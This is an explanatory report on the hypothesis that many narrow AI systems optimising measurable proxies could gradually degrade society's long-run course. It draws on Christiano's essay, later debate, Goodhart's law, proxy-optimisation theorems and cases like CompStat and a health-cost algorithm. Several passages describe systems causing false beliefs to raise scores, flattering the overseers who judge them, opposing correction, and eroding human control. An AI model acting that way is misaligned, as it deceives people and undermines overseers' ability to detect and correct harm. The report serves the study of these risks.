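# Whether many narrow, non-agentic AI systems can together produce a bad long-run outcome

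## The argument and the terms it uses

The slow-rolling catastrophe is a hypothesis about how artificial intelligence (AI) could spoil humanity's long-run future without any machine rebelling or seizing power. In its narrow version, thousands of ordinary programs, all working roughly as their owners intended, would together move society into a bad state that people could no longer get out of. Each program does a single job, such as ranking posts or setting prices, and selects whatever scores best on a number that its owner can measure easily. The phrase comes from *What failure looks like*, an essay that the AI researcher Paul Christiano posted on the forum LessWrong on 17 March 2019, although Christiano meant something broader.

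### Three programs in one city

Three such programs are at work in a hypothetical city. A social network's feed ranker estimates how likely each resident is to click on, reply to, share or linger over each candidate post, and shows the posts with the highest estimates first. An online grocer's price setter changes a few thousand prices every night and keeps the changes that raise the next day's margin. The police department's scheduling tool assigns officers to shifts. City hall judges the department by its monthly count of reported crimes, so the company that sells the tool has tuned it to favour rosters associated with low counts.

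All three numbers improve. *Engagement*, meaning measured user activity such as clicks, replies, shares and time spent, goes up on the network, partly because posts that make people angry draw more replies. The grocer's margin rises, partly because nappies now cost more after nine in the evening, when few parents shop around. Reported crime falls, partly because there is less crime and partly because the rosters leave the station's front desk short-staffed at night, so people who come to report a stolen bicycle see the queue and go home. Nobody at the department asked for this, and nothing in the tool represents the idea of discouraging complainants. The tool selects whatever is associated with low counts, and short-staffed nights happened to be.

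These are *narrow systems*, meaning people built each one for one kind of task and use it only for that task. They are also *non-agentic*, meaning they choose outputs by a score and form no plans to bring about distant results. The two properties are separate. A chess program is narrow but plans many moves ahead. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject is general, and it may or may not plan anything beyond its answer.

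Engagement, margin and reported crime are *proxies*, measurable quantities that people use in place of the thing they care about. Proxies are common because the thing itself often goes unrecorded. *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (2019) describes a medical model built on stroke records. Its makers had no data on whether part of a patient's brain had lost oxygen, only billing codes for strokes. A code appeared on a patient's chart only if the patient could afford to see a doctor, found the time to go, and received the right tests. As a result, the model largely picked out people who use a lot of health care.

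That proxy was poor from the start, but even a decent one tends to stop tracking what it measures once people use it as a target. This is *Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. The city's count of reported crimes, for example, may have tracked actual crime fairly well for decades, but it stopped doing so when a tool began choosing rosters to lower the count.

Each program performs *local optimisation*, which means it improves its own score without accounting for effects elsewhere. The grocer's margin does not include what the parent cut from the rest of the week's shopping, nor does the police count include the thief who tries the same street again.

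Whether this matters in the long run depends on two further ideas. A society's *trajectory* is its long-run course, as opposed to its condition at one moment. The city could be richer this year than last and still be heading for a state in which its residents cannot reliably learn how much crime there is. *Lock-in* is a state of affairs that people can no longer change, even if they want to. Sam Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, pointed out how heavily the argument depends on lock-in. Christiano's slow scenario does not have AI systems directly causing human extinction, so the harm is a permanent loss only if humanity becomes unable to leave the worse path.

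Clarke's example of how people get stuck is also about policing. A department with a crime target and a tight budget does better, on paper, with a cheap predictive algorithm than with extra staff who would think through the algorithm's biases. A chief who sees the harm and drops the algorithm will probably report more crime than before, and could lose their career over it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that the real choice might be between less crime with a biased algorithm and more crime, at higher cost, with biased humans, and that he was unsure people would choose the humans on reflection. Clarke accepted the point, which applies well beyond policing. Whether a proxy-driven system does harm depends on how it compares with whatever would otherwise have made the decision, and the people it replaces have often been working to numerical targets too.

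### Christiano's Part I

Christiano's essay has two parts. Part II describes AI systems that seek influence, and its scenario ends in a sudden breakdown. The narrow version of the argument uses nothing from Part II. Part I, "You get what you measure", opens with an example about a voter.

Suppose a campaigner wants Bob to vote for Alice. The campaigner can try many messages and keep those that work, or can build a predictive model of Bob and search for an action that leads him to vote for Alice. Neither method requires understanding why a message works. Now suppose the campaigner wants to help Bob work out whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Trial and error doesn't work here, because the campaigner won't soon find out which attempts helped, and may never find out. In Christiano's account, data still helps, but only someone who understands the problem well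 enough to know what the data means.

His other examples draw the same contrast. A campaign can count the people it has persuaded, but not the people it has helped to find out what is true. (Christiano credited the researcher Wei Dai with making this particular contrast clear.) A police force can reduce reported crimes and check its success the next month, but it has no record of the crimes it has prevented. It is easier to make people feel less uncertain than to add to what they know, and easier to raise someone's wealth on paper than their effective control over resources. Persuasion, low crime reports and paper wealth are *easily measured goals*, meaning that people can check success quickly and with little effort, and so can improve on it by trial and error.

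People favoured such goals long before computers. Christiano then argues that machine learning, in which a program improves by fitting itself to data, increases their advantage because it allows a huge number of trials and a search over far more possible actions. A team that can run a thousand times as many experiments gets much better at whatever the experiments measure, but little better at anything else.

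One commenter, Tobias Baumann, doubted that AI would change much. He wrote that organisations already pursue what they can measure, and that a generally intelligent system should be able to handle hard-to-measure goals as well. Christiano replied that "machine learning" largely refers to a few technologies that either try many things and do more of what works, or consider many things and do the one that a model predicts will work. He granted that AI need not be especially good at pursuing measurable goals. The argument therefore depends on how people train AI systems, and a training method that worked for hard-to-measure goals would weaken it.

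At present, people who think and talk about the future they want have a strong influence on society's direction. Christiano expected this influence to weaken in the long run relative to forms of reasoning honed by trial and error, until easily measured goals determined that direction. He said people would still grow richer for a while, even as their share of influence shrank.

Meanwhile, the proxies stop tracking what they were meant to measure. Christiano sketched this for several institutions, each with a benign early stage and a bad late one. Companies, measured by profit, at first deliver value to consumers but eventually profit by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable firms and try to use the money to affect the world, but end up surrounded by advisers who merely convince them that they have. Law enforcement reduces complaints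 and increases people's reported sense of security, but later does so by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. Legislation at first seems to address real problems, but eventually works by undermining people's ability to perceive them.

These late stages all damage the instruments that people would use to detect the damage. Words like "deceive" and "manipulate" usually imply intent, so a discussion of non-agentic systems needs definitions that don't require it. *Deception* is causing false beliefs because doing so raises a system's score. *Manipulation* is changing what people believe, want or do by means that bypass their judgement. The short-staffed front desk is a borderline case of deception. It gives the mayor a false belief about crime, but the score depends only on the low count and would be just as good if the mayor saw through it. If city hall had judged the department by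 a survey of how safe residents feel, a false sense of safety would itself have raised the score, and a tool that selected for it would fully meet the definition.

The last step of the argument concerns repair, and explains how a series of failures becomes a long-run trend. Christiano wrote that people will cope for a while by recognising the problems, improving the proxies and adding ad hoc restrictions. In the city, the department might adopt a target for front-desk waiting times. That measure would have gaps too (a clerk can stop the clock by handing out a form), and somebody would have to judge which of many possible repairs to adopt. As the system grows more complex, that judgement becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning, so it too requires trial and error. The process that selects repairs then also follows a measured objective, perhaps over a longer period. Eventually, Christiano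 wrote, reform is opposed by "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals".

He expected no clear moment at which everyone would agree that things had gone wrong. Much of the public would vaguely sense it and might push for reform, mostly in poorly aimed ways. A state that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Educated people would disagree, because people really would be getting richer and it would be fair to ask whether the aims implicit in the AI systems were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. He called this "going out with a whimper".

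Two reactions to the essay bear on the narrow version. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether Part I was a forecast or a description of current events, since his impression, offered without data, was that existing machine-learning systems were already making such problems much worse. Christiano himself said in the comments that Part I was misleading in one respect. He expected potentially catastrophic AI to arrive only shortly before explosive technological growth, so the slow decline might look quite brief to an onlooker. A version about feed rankers and price setters has no such growth to speed events up or make them final, so something else would have to make the outcome permanent.

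### How the narrow version arose

Nothing in Part I limits its argument to narrow systems or to systems without plans. A reader might suppose otherwise because the examples resemble advertising and policing software that already existed in 2019, the text often refers to trial and error, and Christiano first mentions systems with "a detailed understanding of the world" in Part II.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, had already written at length about the danger from agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue goals of their own, and wanted to survey the risks that would remain without it. In "Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI", posted on 19 January 2021, he included Christiano's slow-rolling catastrophe, which he described as a danger from competitive pressure to use narrow, non-agentic systems trained on easily measured goals. He rejected the argument because he doubted that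 such systems could do the things on Christiano's list without general reasoning, that competition would force institutions to give them so much power, and that millions of separate optimisers would push in one direction when their effects could cancel out.

Christiano answered in the comments that he had not drawn this distinction or said anything about narrowness or agency, both of which he considered mostly beside the point. He explained that the systems in Part I do understand the world, and that people are the ones using trial and error. They cannot see how a trained system works, so they choose among systems by watching which ones score well.

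Ngo gave Facebook's news feed as an example of a non-agentic system that steers the future in a weak sense, towards political polarisation. Christiano did not think it steered anything in a meaningful sense, any more than a toaster steers the world towards toast. He thought polarisation was a chance by-product of choosing posts for short-term reasons, so he saw no reason to expect the effect to strengthen as the technology improves. He considered A/B testing, in which a company shows different versions of a product to different users and keeps the one that scores better, much closer to steering. If such tests covered more users and longer periods, he thought, they would push the future towards whatever the company selects for. He agreed that non-agentic reasoning is no great concern if "agentic" covers everything that steers the future.

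Ngo then added a note to the version on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical AI safety discussion, saying that this did not seem to be the intended reading and that he no longer fully endorsed the section. He left the section up there for reference but removed it from the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum. By the end of the exchange, he said he was much more sympathetic to the argument Christiano had actually meant.

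The man said to have proposed the narrow version disowned it, and another man set it out only to reject it. Neither fact is a reason to think it false. Many feed rankers and price setters are already in use, so people can check claims about them against data, which they cannot do with claims about future planning machines. If the harm can come about without planning, safety work aimed only at systems that plan will miss it.

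The argument also needs a distinction that Ngo drew in the exchange, between measurements cheap enough to train a system on and measurements that people can afford only occasionally, to check whether a system already in use is doing a good job. This report calls the first *training feedback* and the second, which is slower and helps people decide whether to keep the system, *deployment feedback*. The grocer's next-day margin is training feedback, while a yearly review of customer complaints or a regulator's investigation is deployment feedback. Another participant guessed that a single deployment check could cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a piece of training feedback. Ngo found this gap reassuring, because a system that has never trained on the expensive checks has had no practice in passing them without doing a good job. Christiano accepted the distinction but expected the gap to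 be much smaller, since developers will look for training methods that do well on the expensive checks too.

Several later arguments are similar enough to the narrow version to be confused with it. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells stories in which AI leads to human extinction although no single human or machine agency is the cause. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that even incremental AI progress, with no overtly hostile system, could erode human influence over society's main systems until the loss amounted to an existential catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as an unintentional, multi-agent risk in which lesser disruptions accumulate and weaken society until a critical event tips it over. In the pathway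 it describes, AI takes over paid work and people can no longer afford the basics.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted technical progress. Ngo has moved some way towards the worry about measurement. In *economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (March 2026), he describes the short-term gains from efficiency as "legible and quantifiable" and the longer-term value of autonomy as hard for economics to capture. The narrow version of the argument depends on a gap between a measure and what it stands for. AI could displace human labour even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted, so evidence about lost jobs does little to support the narrow version.

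### Five premises

Put as strongly as its materials allow, the narrow version consists of five claims.

1. Systems that push hard on a proxy damage what the proxy omits. Neglect is too weak for this premise. A feed ranker that ignored its users' well-being and left it unchanged would be a missed opportunity, and the premise needs the omitted thing to get worse. The evidence to look for is any case in which somebody measured both the proxy and the omitted thing while the pressure on the proxy varied, ideally because an experimenter assigned some people at random to the optimised system and others to an alternative. Cases in which the two rise together under heavy pressure, or in which the damage levels off early, would count against it.

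2. The damage adds up across systems instead of cancelling. If one grocer's price setter errs upwards and its neighbour's errs downwards, shoppers cross the street. If both err upwards on the same goods, they have nowhere to go. Mistakes that different systems make on the same cases are *correlated errors*, and what bears on the premise is how often separately built systems make them, beyond what chance would produce. Shared suppliers and shared training data are an obvious place to look. So are measurements of whole markets and populations, because a result from one firm cannot show whether a competitor offsets it.

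3. Some of the systems mislead the people who would notice. Here the useful comparison is between what people believe or approve of after using a system and what is true, and whether that gap widens as training on their approval continues. It also matters who gets misled. A feed that misinforms its users about celebrities hides nothing from a regulator, whereas a tool that flatters the managers who decide whether to keep it corrupts the deployment feedback itself.

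4. None of this needs systems that plan. Simple algorithms that anyone can inspect make the best test, since if harm of the first three kinds appears there, hidden planning cannot explain it. Harms that show up only in systems able to model the world and anticipate opposition would tell the other way. The planning must also be absent from the human side, or at least not be doing the work. When executives adopt a price setter because they want to collude, the plan is theirs and the software is a tool for it.

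5. Society does not correct the damage in time. The record of regulators, courts and companies bears on this: how long they took to act on a known harm from a measured target, whether the fix held, and whether the damaged thing recovered. Delay alone is not lock-in. Clarke listed five forces that could turn one into the other, namely competition, lobbying by those who profit, honest uncertainty about whether things are getting worse, dependence on the systems, and opposition from the systems themselves. The last is hard to square with the fourth premise, at least in any deliberate form, so the narrow version has to rely mainly on the other four.

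The conclusion requires all five premises. Someone who gives each an 80 percent chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give all five together about one chance in three. If the fourth fails, the argument becomes the familiar one about agentic AI, which other people have made better. If the third fails, the damage happens visibly, and the fifth becomes much harder to believe. If only the fifth fails, the harm is real and possibly large, but societies have lived through similar harm before, as when a city finds out what happened at the front desk and pays for another clerk.

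## How pursuing a measured proxy harms what is not measured

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that patterns in past data tend to break down when policymakers start using them as a means of control. This law does not by itself imply that what is not measured gets worse, which the first premise requires. If a school's test scores stop reflecting learning, the school loses a source of information, but its pupils may still be learning as much as before.

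### Four ways a proxy and its goal come apart

People have used the term "Goodhart's law" for several different failures. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) separate four of them in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, and some do much more damage than others.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the mildest form. The proxy equals the goal plus random error, so selecting the highest scores also favors errors that raise the score. Suppose an employer hires using a test where ability and luck both follow bell curves and contribute equally to the variation in scores. Applicants who score 10 points above average will, on average, be only 5 points above average in ability. The employer still does better than by hiring at random. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

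*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not beyond it. For example, wind speed rises regularly with height only within the lowest layer of the atmosphere. An engineer who kept choosing taller masts based on measurements near the ground would eventually leave that layer. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning.

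In *causal* Goodhart, acting on the proxy breaks its connection with the goal. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) gives the example that pupils who sit near the front of a class typically get better grades. If a teacher moves the weakest pupils to the front, this relationship will probably disappear, because sitting there didn't cause the better grades.

In *adversarial* Goodhart, other people with their own goals respond to the measure. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) recounts an example from French colonial Hanoi, where the authorities paid a bounty for rat tails. Rat catchers cut off the tails and let the rats go so they would breed and supply more tails.

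The short-staffed front desk in the hypothetical city is a causal failure, because the rosters changed how many victims reported crimes. Selecting high scores can by itself produce regressional and extremal failures, but a causal failure also requires an intervention that changes the system being measured. Here, the department intervened by putting the rosters into effect, and no adversary was needed. An adversarial failure requires somebody who reacts to the measure, which people readily do.

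None of the four guarantees that the goal declines. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the law *weak* when pushing further on the measure becomes useless for the goal and *strong* when it becomes harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur, which is the tail of the gap's distribution. If very large gaps are extremely rare, the top-scoring options still score well partly on merit. If the tail is long, a search over enough options tends to find the ones where the measure is most wrong. A feed ranker searches over many posts, so the tail affects its results more than those of an editor choosing among twenty, but nobody can determine the tail's shape from the measure alone.

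It is disputed whether strong or weak failure should be the default. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that strong failure plausibly is, because the conditions for a better outcome are narrow and developers cannot locate the breaking point in advance. Developers' inability to locate that point is a good reason for caution, but it is weaker as evidence that harm will occur, because not knowing the shape of a tail does not show that it is long. The paper's argument also concerns general-purpose systems, and its conclusion about loss of control depends on the further claim that agentic systems will come to resist correction. An argument about narrow, non-agentic systems cannot assume this.

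### Why effort leaves the unmeasured task

Economists had a more specific account of the damage by 1991. Teachers were then arguing over proposals to pay them by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity and good writing in order to drill what the tests covered. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents a model in which the opponents can be right. In the model, a *principal*, such as a school or a homeowner, hires an *agent* to do work that the principal cannot fully observe.

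The agent divides effort between two tasks, and the burden of the work on the agent depends only on the total effort. Pay is a fixed sum plus a rate for each unit of measured performance. The agent will split effort between the tasks only if an extra hour earns the same on both. If one task isn't measured, an extra hour on it earns nothing, so any positive rate on the measured task draws all the paid effort there. The principal can protect the unmeasured task only by lowering the reward for the measured one.

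Their clearest result concerns a building contractor. The homeowner can check whether the work finished on time, but cannot measure courtesy, helpful advice or attention to detail, and the job is worthless if the contractor gives no effort to those. The best contract of this type pays a fixed wage with no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk. A bonus would make the homeowner worse off, because the contractor would finish on time and neglect everything else.

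Pursuing a proxy harms what it omits when the two compete for something scarce, but not when work on one makes the other easier. In the teaching version, let *B₁* be the value of a little more effort on basic skills and *B₂* the value of a little more on higher-order thinking. The best reward for test results rises and falls with *B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂)*, where *C₁₂* is how much harder effort on one task makes the other, and *C₂₂* is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the teacher does more of it. When the tasks compete for the teacher's time, *C₁₂* is positive and the best reward shrinks, possibly below zero. When doing one makes the other easier, *C₁₂* is negative and the school should reward test results more strongly, because the unmeasured skill benefits too.

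Holmstrom and Milgrom offered evidence that firms adjust their contracts in this way. Fast-food franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 percent of sales and kept the rest, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentive pay. According to their model, this is because a franchisee who neglects the restaurant's long-term value bears the loss, whereas a manager on commission would run down someone else's asset. In the electronics industry, difficulty measuring individual sales was the best predictor that a company would employ its own sales staff rather than use independent representatives.

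Two features of the model are hard to apply to software. The first is the fixed wage, which works because people do some work without a bonus and, within limits, will divide it among tasks as the principal asks. A pricing program, by contrast, has no basis for choosing one price over another without a score to raise, so its owner can weaken the incentive only by limiting what the program may change or by giving it a different score.

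The second is job design. In the model, it is better to put the easily measured tasks in one job and the hard-to-measure tasks in another, with strong incentives only in the first. Narrow systems seem to fit this advice well, since a program that only sets prices has no other tasks to neglect. But the separation protects only tasks that draw on a different pool of effort. The grocer's price setter and the parent's weekly budget draw on the same money, even though the software only sets prices.

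### Ten units of effort

Pursuing the same proxy can first help and then harm. Suppose a town has ten units of effort to divide between a measured good *m* and an unmeasured good *u*. The true value to its residents is √*m* + √*u*, so each extra unit of either good adds less than the one before. A program measures only *m* and tries to raise it.

| Stage | *m* (the proxy) | *u* | Idle effort | True value |
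|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3.65 |
| Idle units put to work | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4.47 |
| Effort taken from *u* | 8 | 2 | 0 | 4.24 |
| Nearly all effort on *m* | 9.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 3.66 |
| All effort on *m* | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.16 |

The proxy rises at every stage. True value also rises while there are idle units, then falls, slowly at first, and drops below its starting level only when *m* passes about 9.7. Anyone who compared the town with how it started would approve of the program over almost the whole range of *m*, even though residents lose value once *m* passes 5.

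*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) generalises this pattern. In its model, people care about any number of attributes of the world, and more of each is better. A constraint limits the feasible combinations, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. People give a machine a proxy that rewards some attributes and omits at least one, and the machine changes the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

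They prove in their first theorem that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the machine could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute. That would improve the proxy, so the process would not yet have settled. The proof does not require the machine to dislike the omitted attribute or even to represent it.

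The main theorem concerns the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and are at least as good as a chosen level of well-being. Suppose this set is *compact* for every level, which roughly means that nobody can keep moving in one direction forever without either running out of resources or making things worse than the chosen level. Then, for any incomplete proxy and any level of well-being, however low, the machine will eventually push the world down to that level or lower, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The converse also holds, so a guarantee this general requires the set to be compact. It is sufficient that each additional unit of an attribute adds less value relative to the resources it uses, that the attributes contribute separately to value and to resource use, and that resource use keeps rising at some minimum rate.

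They illustrated the model with a recommender system that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The highest possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. If the system pursues only revenue and engagement quality, and the others cannot fall below zero, those two end at about 7.1 each and the others at zero, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, which began with high diversity and well-being, true value rose, levelled off and then fell quickly. It eventually fell below its starting point for every pair of attributes they tried as a proxy. The example uses no data from a real feed.

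### When the harm does not appear

The theorem's result depends heavily on the proviso about floors. In the town, *u* cannot go below zero and true value cannot end below 3.16, so the outcome is never arbitrarily bad. If the town starts with 2 units on each good and 6 idle, true value begins at 2.83, so a program that drives *u* to zero still leaves residents better off than they were at the start.

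The philosopher Sven Neth makes this objection in general form in *Against Proxy Optimization*. He points out that the theorem shows only that optimisation would do great harm if the floors were low, and they might not be. He also finds the compactness condition too strict, because it excludes any measure of value that has a lowest possible level. Proxies can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

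He replaces it with a condition he calls *Actual Balance*. It holds if some omitted attribute is now above its floor, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present. Complete optimisation of the proxy then leaves people worse off than they are today. This test is more useful than compactness because people can apply it to actual cases. For the grocer, the omitted attribute might be what families can afford to eat, and most people would agree that no gain in the grocer's margin could compensate for driving that to its minimum. The condition fails for a feed whose proxy omits variety in typefaces. Like the original theorem, though, it describes only where the process ends, not how fast it gets there, and a system that a company replaces after three years may never get close.

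Stopping early is therefore one way to avoid the damage. Manheim suggests using a measure to set a standard or provide a limited reward, instead of maximising it. In the town, raising *m* to 5 and then stopping would have given the best possible result. Manheim also recommends using several imperfect measures together, because each tends to limit the excesses that the others encourage.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to require the machine to leave omitted attributes exactly as they are, so that gains on the proxy are real gains. Under this rule, the town's program would use up the idle effort and halt at *m* = 5. But the rule is hard to state when nobody has a list of what to protect. The second remedy is to keep changing the proxy so that it always rewards whatever matters most at the moment. This guarantees an improvement only if the machine wastes no resources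 and changes the world slowly relative to how fast people react. If the machine might waste resources, the most cautious choice is to switch it off immediately.

Neth replies that people who could measure each attribute whenever it became important would hardly have needed a proxy. That is a little too strong, because a measurement can be too expensive to use in training but affordable once a year. A town that surveyed *u* annually could correct a program that moved one unit of effort a year, but not one that moved five a night. The remedy depends on the gap between training feedback and deployment feedback, so the speed of correction is a separate premise.

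Other recent theory suggests that a very small error in the proxy can be enough to cause harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a system that can stay at an intermediate goal or move on to a final goal worth a large reward *M*, after which it spends a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy mistakenly gives the intermediate goal a reward of one twentieth of *M*, the best strategy under the proxy is to stay there and never reach the final goal. But this result concerns a system that maximises its average reward over many steps. A program that sets tonight's prices to maximise tomorrow's margin doesn't optimise over long sequences of steps, so the result adds little to the case for harm from non-agentic systems.

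### Crime counts under CompStat

Policing is the oldest large test of this theory. In 1994 the New York Police Department introduced CompStat, a system of computerised crime maps, statistics and regular meetings at which senior officials questioned precinct commanders about their numbers. The most important numbers were for *index crimes*, the serious offences that make up the headline crime rate. In a 2011 survey, 79 percent of the 166 police agencies that replied said they used CompStat.

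*Metrics Management and Bureaucratic Accountability* (Eckhouse 2020) models how such monitoring affects a conscientious officer. The officer can shirk, do work with a guaranteed visible result such as a minor arrest, or begin a long project such as an investigation, which may come to nothing. A supervisor who checks halfway through cannot distinguish a stalled investigation from shirking, so more checking discourages both. Suppose an officer values a long project at 10 and minor arrests at 8, half of all long projects stall, and the penalty for being caught with nothing to show is 10. The officer will switch to minor arrests once the chance of a check exceeds 40 percent, even though both officer and supervisor would prefer the investigation.

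Her data on American cities fit the model. CompStat was associated with at least 3,500 extra minor arrests per city per year and with no fall in serious crime. Manipulation normally leaves no trace in the records, so she looked at how often police marked reported rapes as "unfounded", meaning they had concluded that the rape did not happen. Those markings increased substantially under CompStat. The share of crimes that police counted as solved also rose, but officers can manipulate that figure too.

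Unlike the previous study, Obed Pasha's analysis of 14 years of data from small and medium-sized American cities found some reduction in crime under CompStat, varying by type of crime, though crime trends in the cities that adopted it may already have been different. Arrests increased in both studies, and Pasha also found a higher risk of arrest for Black people, especially juveniles.

The most direct evidence of altered records comes from retired New York police officers. In 2012, Eterno, Verma and Silverman emailed a survey to 4,069 of them, received 1,962 replies and analysed 1,770 (*Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting*, 2014). They asked whether the officers personally knew of crime reports changed to make the figures look better. Among those who retired before CompStat, 30.3 percent did, compared with 34.5 percent of those who retired between 1994 and 2001 and 55.5 percent of those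 who retired between 2002 and 2012. The share who knew of five or more instances was 15 percent, 13 percent and 28 percent in the same three periods.

Most of the reported manipulation came in CompStat's later years rather than as soon as the target arrived, and it followed a fall in the pressure to report accurately. Officers rated the pressure they felt on a scale from 1 to 10. Average pressure to reduce index crime rose from 4.46 before CompStat to 5.45 in its early years and 6.36 later. Average pressure to report accurately rose from 5.25 to 5.75, then fell back to 5.28. One reading is that a strong target is tolerable as long as somebody pushes about as hard for honest records, but averages from three periods can't establish this.

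Hospital records add to the suspicion. Eterno and colleagues note that emergency-room visits for assault in the city rose from 25,181 in 1999 to 47,779 in 2006, while the police reported a substantial decline in assaults. Changes in how hospitals recorded visits could explain part of the difference.

The survey's respondents chose to take part, were recalling events from years earlier, and may have got some of their "personal knowledge" from colleagues. The Marron Institute's *Is the NYPD Juking Its Stats?* found the term "smoking gun" surprising given these weaknesses. It also quotes William Bratton, who introduced CompStat as commissioner. Responding to an earlier survey by two of the same researchers, he granted that some manipulation of figures occurs but thought the wider evidence was inconsistent with the fall in crime being an illusion. Bratton had a reputation to defend, but his point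 is sound, because crime could have fallen a long way even if officers exaggerated the fall.

The harm therefore appeared in the number of people arrested for minor offences and in the quality of the records, not in measurably worse crime. Departments did count arrests, but as a measure of officers' productivity. *Measuring Performance in a Modern Police Organization* (Sparrow, 2015) reported that only a few departments regularly surveyed citizens' satisfaction. *Measuring What Matters* argues that departments track the benefits of enforcement so much more closely than its burdens that their evaluations often leave the burdens out.

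According to Eckhouse, New York police in 2002 recorded a series of related sexual assaults in one neighbourhood as trespassing and other minor offences. As a result, nobody noticed the pattern for two months, until the attacker confessed and a detective looked back through the complaints.

CompStat is good evidence that strong pressure to meet a target can harm what the target leaves out, but it is poor evidence about narrow AI because human officers manipulated the figures and understood what they were doing.

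### Health costs as a stand-in for need

In a case that came to light in 2019, American hospitals and insurers used commercial software to decide which patients should receive extra care, such as additional nursing support. The software was supposed to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted patients' future medical costs instead. Costs appear in insurance records for every patient, and sick people generally cost more.

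*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) compared the software's scores with patients' illnesses at a large academic hospital. Among patients with scores high enough for automatic selection, Black patients had 26.3 percent more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But American health care spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because they had worse access to care, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same predicted cost. Selecting by illness would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

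Nobody had instructed the software to consider race, and it did not plan anything. The study also shows how leaving something out of a measure harms people when they compete for a scarce resource, because a programme with limited places that admits a healthier patient has one fewer for a sicker patient. But the study compared two ways of choosing patients at one time, and did not show that need went increasingly unmet as cost prediction improved. Nor did it show that patients would have fared better without any software, when doctors and administrators would have used their own rough measures.

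The repair was quick compared with the police case. The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which confirmed the problem in national data on about 3.7 million patients. Together they tried a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced their measure of the bias by 84 percent. New York State's regulators wrote to the manufacturer's parent company, UnitedHealth, the month the study appeared. The better measure already existed in the patients' records, and the manufacturer lost little by adopting it. In the police case, the people who controlled the records were also evaluated by them.

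### Do abler agents serve people worse?

If a proxy does more damage the harder a system pursues it, more capable systems should be more dangerous to the people who use them. The economist Robin Hanson doubted this in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, his reply to Christiano's essay. Economists have long studied what goes wrong when one party (the agent) acts for another (the principal). Agents who know more than their principals can collect *agency rents*, meaning pay or advantage beyond what the job requires, and principals get less than they hoped for.

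Hanson thought it plausible that such losses grow roughly in proportion to the activity. If AI doubles what people get done, it may also double what they lose to imperfect agents, but they are still better off overall. He thought Christiano's scenario required losses to outgrow the gains until people are catastrophically worse off. He knew of nothing in the literature to support that. Its models typically predict limited and modest losses, even though they usually assume perfectly rational agents. He gave the example of a twelve-year-old monarch who must choose advisers, where it is far from obvious that the child does worse with more capable ones.

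Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the same literature and thought it offered little evidence either way. They asked Christiano whether his scenario implied unusually high agency rents, and he said it did not. In his scenario, AI systems might collect ordinary rents, accumulate them, and eventually have more influence over the future than people do. Agency models cover the size of the rents but not what agents later do with them. Carlier and Davidson also found that the models seldom cover the relevant situation. They searched extensively and found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, which rules out harmful actions the principal did not foresee.

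Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, challenged the assumption that someone enforces the contract. Economic agents behave tolerably because courts and rivals punish the worst abuses. Enforcement is weaker in politics, and he gave examples of child rulers whose protectors deposed them, including Edward V of England and Athitayawong of Ayutthaya, who reigned for 36 days. Commenters pointed out that these examples were selective. Adult rulers also lose their thrones to advisers, so the evidence would have to show that children lose them more often.

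Hanson was not persuaded by the complaint about missing models. He argued that real principals are often unaware of what their agents can do, and that if this caused large losses that existing models could not explain, economists would have had good reason to write new ones.

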